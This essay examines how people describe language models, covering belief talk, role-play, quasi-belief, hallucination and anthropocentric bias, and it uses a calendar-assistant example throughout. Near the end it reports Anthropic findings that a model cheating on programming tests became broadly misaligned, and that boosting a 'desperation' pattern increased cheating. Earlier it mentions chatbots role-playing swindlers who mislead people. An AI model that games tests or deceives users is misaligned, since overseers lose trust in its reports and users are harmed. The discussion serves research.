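His remedy is for us to keep reminding ourselves what a language model does. If we prompt it with "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are in an important sense asking which words are likely to come next. He argues that knowing which words are likely is different from knowing a fact. A model may "know" that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that it knows that twinkle twinkle little.

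The distinction is sound, but the experiment with the unnamed spider is evidence that a network can have more than the first kind of information.

Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. We could therefore say, "The program had encoded the meeting as being on Tuesday." This is a good replacement in many ways, because it points to the room booking without implying anything about memory. But it is true only if the program has such a state, which somebody would have to check. It also leaves open whether the program uses that state to book the room, since an encyclopedia stores facts without acting on them.

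Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says that his subject is the use of words. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for a model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He is replying to the many readers who took him to mean that chatbots are just next-token predictors and can't have beliefs.

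On this view, the word becomes more appropriate by degrees. It was originally used for people, who can find something out, for example by checking whether there is water in a pot, and then act differently. A robot with a camera can check in this way, but a simple chatbot can't. The word would therefore fit an assistant program that opens the calendar, finds the meeting on Wednesday and corrects its own reminder better than it would fit one that only continues the text. Shanahan doesn't say how much of this a system must be able to do before we can drop the caveats, so two careful speakers could still disagree about the same program.

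### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character, and applies mental words to that character. The character can have beliefs and intentions even if the program has none. Our sentence becomes "The program was playing an assistant who believed the meeting was on Tuesday." We can still predict that such an assistant would book the room for Tuesday.

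"Role play with large language models" gives the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022. If the model says that France are the champions, it is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from between France's win in 2018 and Argentina's in 2022, who would have believed that.

The account also distinguishes between saying something false in good faith, making it up, and lying. Shanahan and colleagues say we can find out which of these a chatbot is role-playing by regenerating its reply. The answers will vary widely if it is making things up, but will be much the same if it is playing someone who is sincerely mistaken.

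Suppose we run the assistant program five more times on the same emails. If "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.95, it will appear in all five reminders about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If its probability is only 0.245, this will happen about once in 1,100 attempts. We can therefore tell an unlucky draw from a settled error without looking inside the network. A lie may also be consistent, so to expose one we have to ask in different contexts. A chatbot that plays a dishonest car dealer will mislead each buyer about whatever that buyer doesn't know.

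Regenerating replies can also show that a mental description is false. If we ask a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, then generate its final reply several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. "It was thinking of a teapot" would be wrong. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a program could avoid this by writing the object in hidden text, and current models that generate intermediate tokens can do that.

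But "role-play" has connotations too. An actor who plays Hamlet has his own beliefs, so a listener may imagine a real personality behind the chatbot's character. Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is one and say that it is "role-play all the way down". They wrote mainly about base models, and they say it is unclear how well the metaphor fits after reinforcement learning. Playing a role can also have real consequences. If a program playing a swindler has access to email and a bank account, its victims lose actual money.

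### Mental words with a qualifier

Some writers instead keep the mental word and add an adjective or a prefix. The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul say that language models have "instrumental knowledge". Freire and colleagues explain this as statistical connections that support useful predictions, without the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have.

The term doesn't fit our sentence, because nobody can know that the meeting is on Tuesday if it is on Wednesday. We would have to say something like "The program's instrumental knowledge of email threads led it to the wrong day," which describes the program's general skill but omits the particular mistake.

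Mariel Goddu and colleagues replied to Yildirim and Paul that language models don't know anything, and called it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit them with even part of human knowledge. They worry that people will misjudge the limits of the technology. That worry is reasonable, because a reader who forgets the adjective is left with "knowledge". But readers could draw the wrong conclusion even if Yildirim and Paul have described the models correctly.

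Chalmers uses the prefix "quasi-". In his account, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it has a mind. "The program quasi-believed that the meeting was on Tuesday" is short and covers the reminder and the room booking. A quasi-belief depends only on behaviour, whereas an F-belief requires an internal state of the right kind. The drawback is that few people outside philosophy know the word, and those who have to guess what "quasi" removes may guess wrong.

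Chalmers also wants researchers to look inside models for "generalized propositional attitudes," which Millière and Buckner describe as states that resemble beliefs and desires but need not share all the properties of the human versions. Such states are hard to identify. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed that a belief-like state should track the truth, fit logically with the system's other states, be readable by the same method across topics, and be used by the model. They also tested popular probes for whether a model represents a statement as true. After training on ordinary statements, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. A researcher using such a probe might conclude that a program believes both that the meeting is on Tuesday and that it isn't.

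We can also keep the ordinary word and state its scope: "Throughout this conversation, the program took the meeting to be on Tuesday, so check the room booking; it won't remember if you correct it." This gives the colleague everything she needs. Freire and colleagues accept mental words as shorthand if the speaker states their scope and distinguishes a comparison of functions from a claim about underlying capacities. But the message is long, and someone who passes it on will probably shorten it to "The program thought it was Tuesday", just as headline writers dropped "evaluation" from the name of a benchmark.

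### Hallucinations, mirages and bullshit

When a chatbot states something false, people often say that it hallucinated. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, so the word may suggest that a chatbot normally perceives reality and has briefly lost touch with it. The word fits our example particularly badly, because "Tuesday" did appear in the first email.

Freire and colleagues collect several alternatives to "hallucination". Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation", the term for false memories that some patients produce without intending to deceive. This removes the suggestion that the model perceives something, but it implies that the model sincerely believes what it says, as the patient does.

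Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer the word "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. The word is a useful warning that fluent text can be false. But we normally blame people for bullshit because they could have cared about the truth. The term also covers true statements as well as false ones, so even a correct reminder from a model would count as bullshit.

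Mills and Angell suggest "AI mirage", which attributes the illusion to the person looking at the program rather than to the program itself. The term suits a user who mistakes fluent text for expertise, but not the colleague, who reads the reminder correctly and comes to the meeting on the wrong day because the reminder is wrong.

Teachers can say that the program gave an incorrect answer, as Ruiz and Glazer recommend. "Error" has the fewest unwanted associations, and Dijkstra would have approved of it. It is also the least specific term, because it covers an outdated date, an invented book and an arithmetic mistake, which need different checks. For the reminder, "It used the date from the old email" is better than any of these terms, if that is what happened.

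Comparisons with familiar things raise similar problems. Some researchers compare a language model to a library, which emphasises its dependence on what people have written. The philosopher Harvey Lederman objects that models also transform and recombine that material. The comparison also leaves out that a model can take actions, such as sending a reminder, and get them wrong.

### What avoidance can hide

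Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers who guard against claiming too much for language models can make the opposite mistake. They use "anthropocentric bias" to mean judging models by human standards without good reason and refusing to recognise real abilities that differ from ours. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates this to "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's word for a similar mistake about animals. Researchers may also compare models with an idealised human who never makes mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this habit "anthropofabulation", a term it takes from Buckner.

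One form of the bias is to assume that failing a test always shows a lack of the ability being tested. In a study of sentences with clauses nested inside one another, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

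The wording of a question can also hide a model's ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, and also checked which sentence it gave the higher probability. The probabilities often revealed more grammatical competence than the answers did.

Another form is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. For example, Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 is unlike the one taught in schools, but that wouldn't make it a less real method of addition. Millière and Rathkopf think what matters is whether a method works generally on new cases.

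One objection is that human thought is the only standard we have, especially for systems trained on human writing. One reply is that we can start from human abilities when deciding what to look for, but shouldn't require a system to match the human version in every feature.

A sceptic can reply that almost any failure can be excused in this way. Models did well on letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" until Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell changed the order of the alphabet. The two researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues answered that the new version required counting positions, which models do badly without extra tools. Millière and Rathkopf propose testing such excuses by whether the cause of the failure lies in parts of the system that don't explain its successes. Researchers can then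 check the excuse as a claim about mechanism.

Even if Millière and Rathkopf are right, someone could recognise every ability they describe without using mental words like "think". They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so that nobody can accuse them of assuming that models have human knowledge.

Negative descriptions can also claim too much. Lin criticises two academic publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, for stating in their policies that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". He objects that this treats such thinking as something a system has completely or not at all. He would rather ask which tasks are at issue and how reliably a particular system does them.

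### Arguments from usefulness

Shanahan and colleagues admit that precise substitutes for mental words often produce clumsy prose that is hard to follow. Giving up mental words also means losing a useful shorthand, since "The model thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" lets a colleague predict many outputs at once. The critics' best reply is that a short sentence doesn't need a mental word. From "It is using Tuesday as the date", the colleague can make nearly the same predictions, without some of the wrong ones that "thinks" invites, such as that a correction will last. But this reply works best for simple mistakes. It is much harder to find a short substitute for "The model suspects that the user is testing it."

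Some developers say that thinking about models in human terms helps them predict the effects of training. In early 2026 Anthropic published an argument of this kind, which it calls the persona selection model. It holds that a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic's researchers had found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. We have little reason to expect this if we say only that the model "learned to exploit faulty tests", but it is less surprising if we ask what sort of character cheats. Thinking about character also suggests telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it no longer implies a bad character. When the researchers did this, the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

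Another Anthropic team reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal patterns for emotion concepts. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks. The team called such patterns "functional emotions" but did not claim that the model feels anything.

Critics can accept these results and still object to the vocabulary. The predictions are about a character, so Shanahan's role-play account could support them too. Someone can predict what Hamlet will do without believing that he exists. Companies also have a commercial interest in products that seem human. Freire and colleagues discuss "humanwashing", in which firms present AI products as humanlike in ways that mislead people about the products' abilities and possible harms. This doesn't make the experiments wrong, but it is a reason not to use a term in advertising just because it helps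 researchers plan training, since nobody explains there what "functional" means.

### Guidance, and whether it works

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, tells journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems or use gendered pronouns for them. Freire and colleagues prefer "AI system" to "AI", and report proposals that manuals should say a program "processes" or "analyzes" a question rather than "understands" it. "Analyzes" still has human associations, because people analyze things too. For programs that pursue goals with some independence, Freire and colleagues propose "agentic tool", which is meant to acknowledge that independence while leaving responsibility with people.

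They mainly recommend describing specific capacities that somebody has demonstrated. Suppose the developers test the assistant program on 200 threads in which the organiser moves a meeting, and it names the right day in 190. If the colleague hears that "it gets the day right in about 95 per cent of threads like this", she can judge how far to rely on the next reminder, which she can't do from any version of our sentence. But she still won't know why this reminder was wrong, so she needs both kinds of description.

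There is much less evidence that new wording changes what readers believe. Freire and colleagues concede that few of the studies they review directly manipulate anthropomorphic framing. Inie and colleagues did manipulate it, and found no overall difference in trust. Other experiments changed how a chatbot talked, not how people described it. Theo Araujo found that a chatbot with a human name, informal language and other conversational cues seemed more human than a machine-like version, but his experiment couldn't show which cues made the difference. Park and colleagues found that empathetic language made a program seem more human when it was presented as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name.

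A related problem with Shanahan's advice to remember the mechanism is that learning how a system works doesn't always seem to weaken the impression that it resembles a person. Jessica Van Brummelen and colleagues taught students to program Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in week-long workshops. Afterwards, the students rated Alexa as more intelligent, felt closer to it, and didn't see it as significantly less human.

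Researchers could test the replacements directly by telling one group that the program "thought" the meeting was on Tuesday, and other groups that it "had encoded" this, that it "quasi-believed" this, or that its output contained an error. They could then ask every group whether someone should check the room booking and whether the program will remember a correction. If readers of "had encoded" were as likely as readers of "thought" to expect it to remember, there would be little reason to use the clumsier wording.
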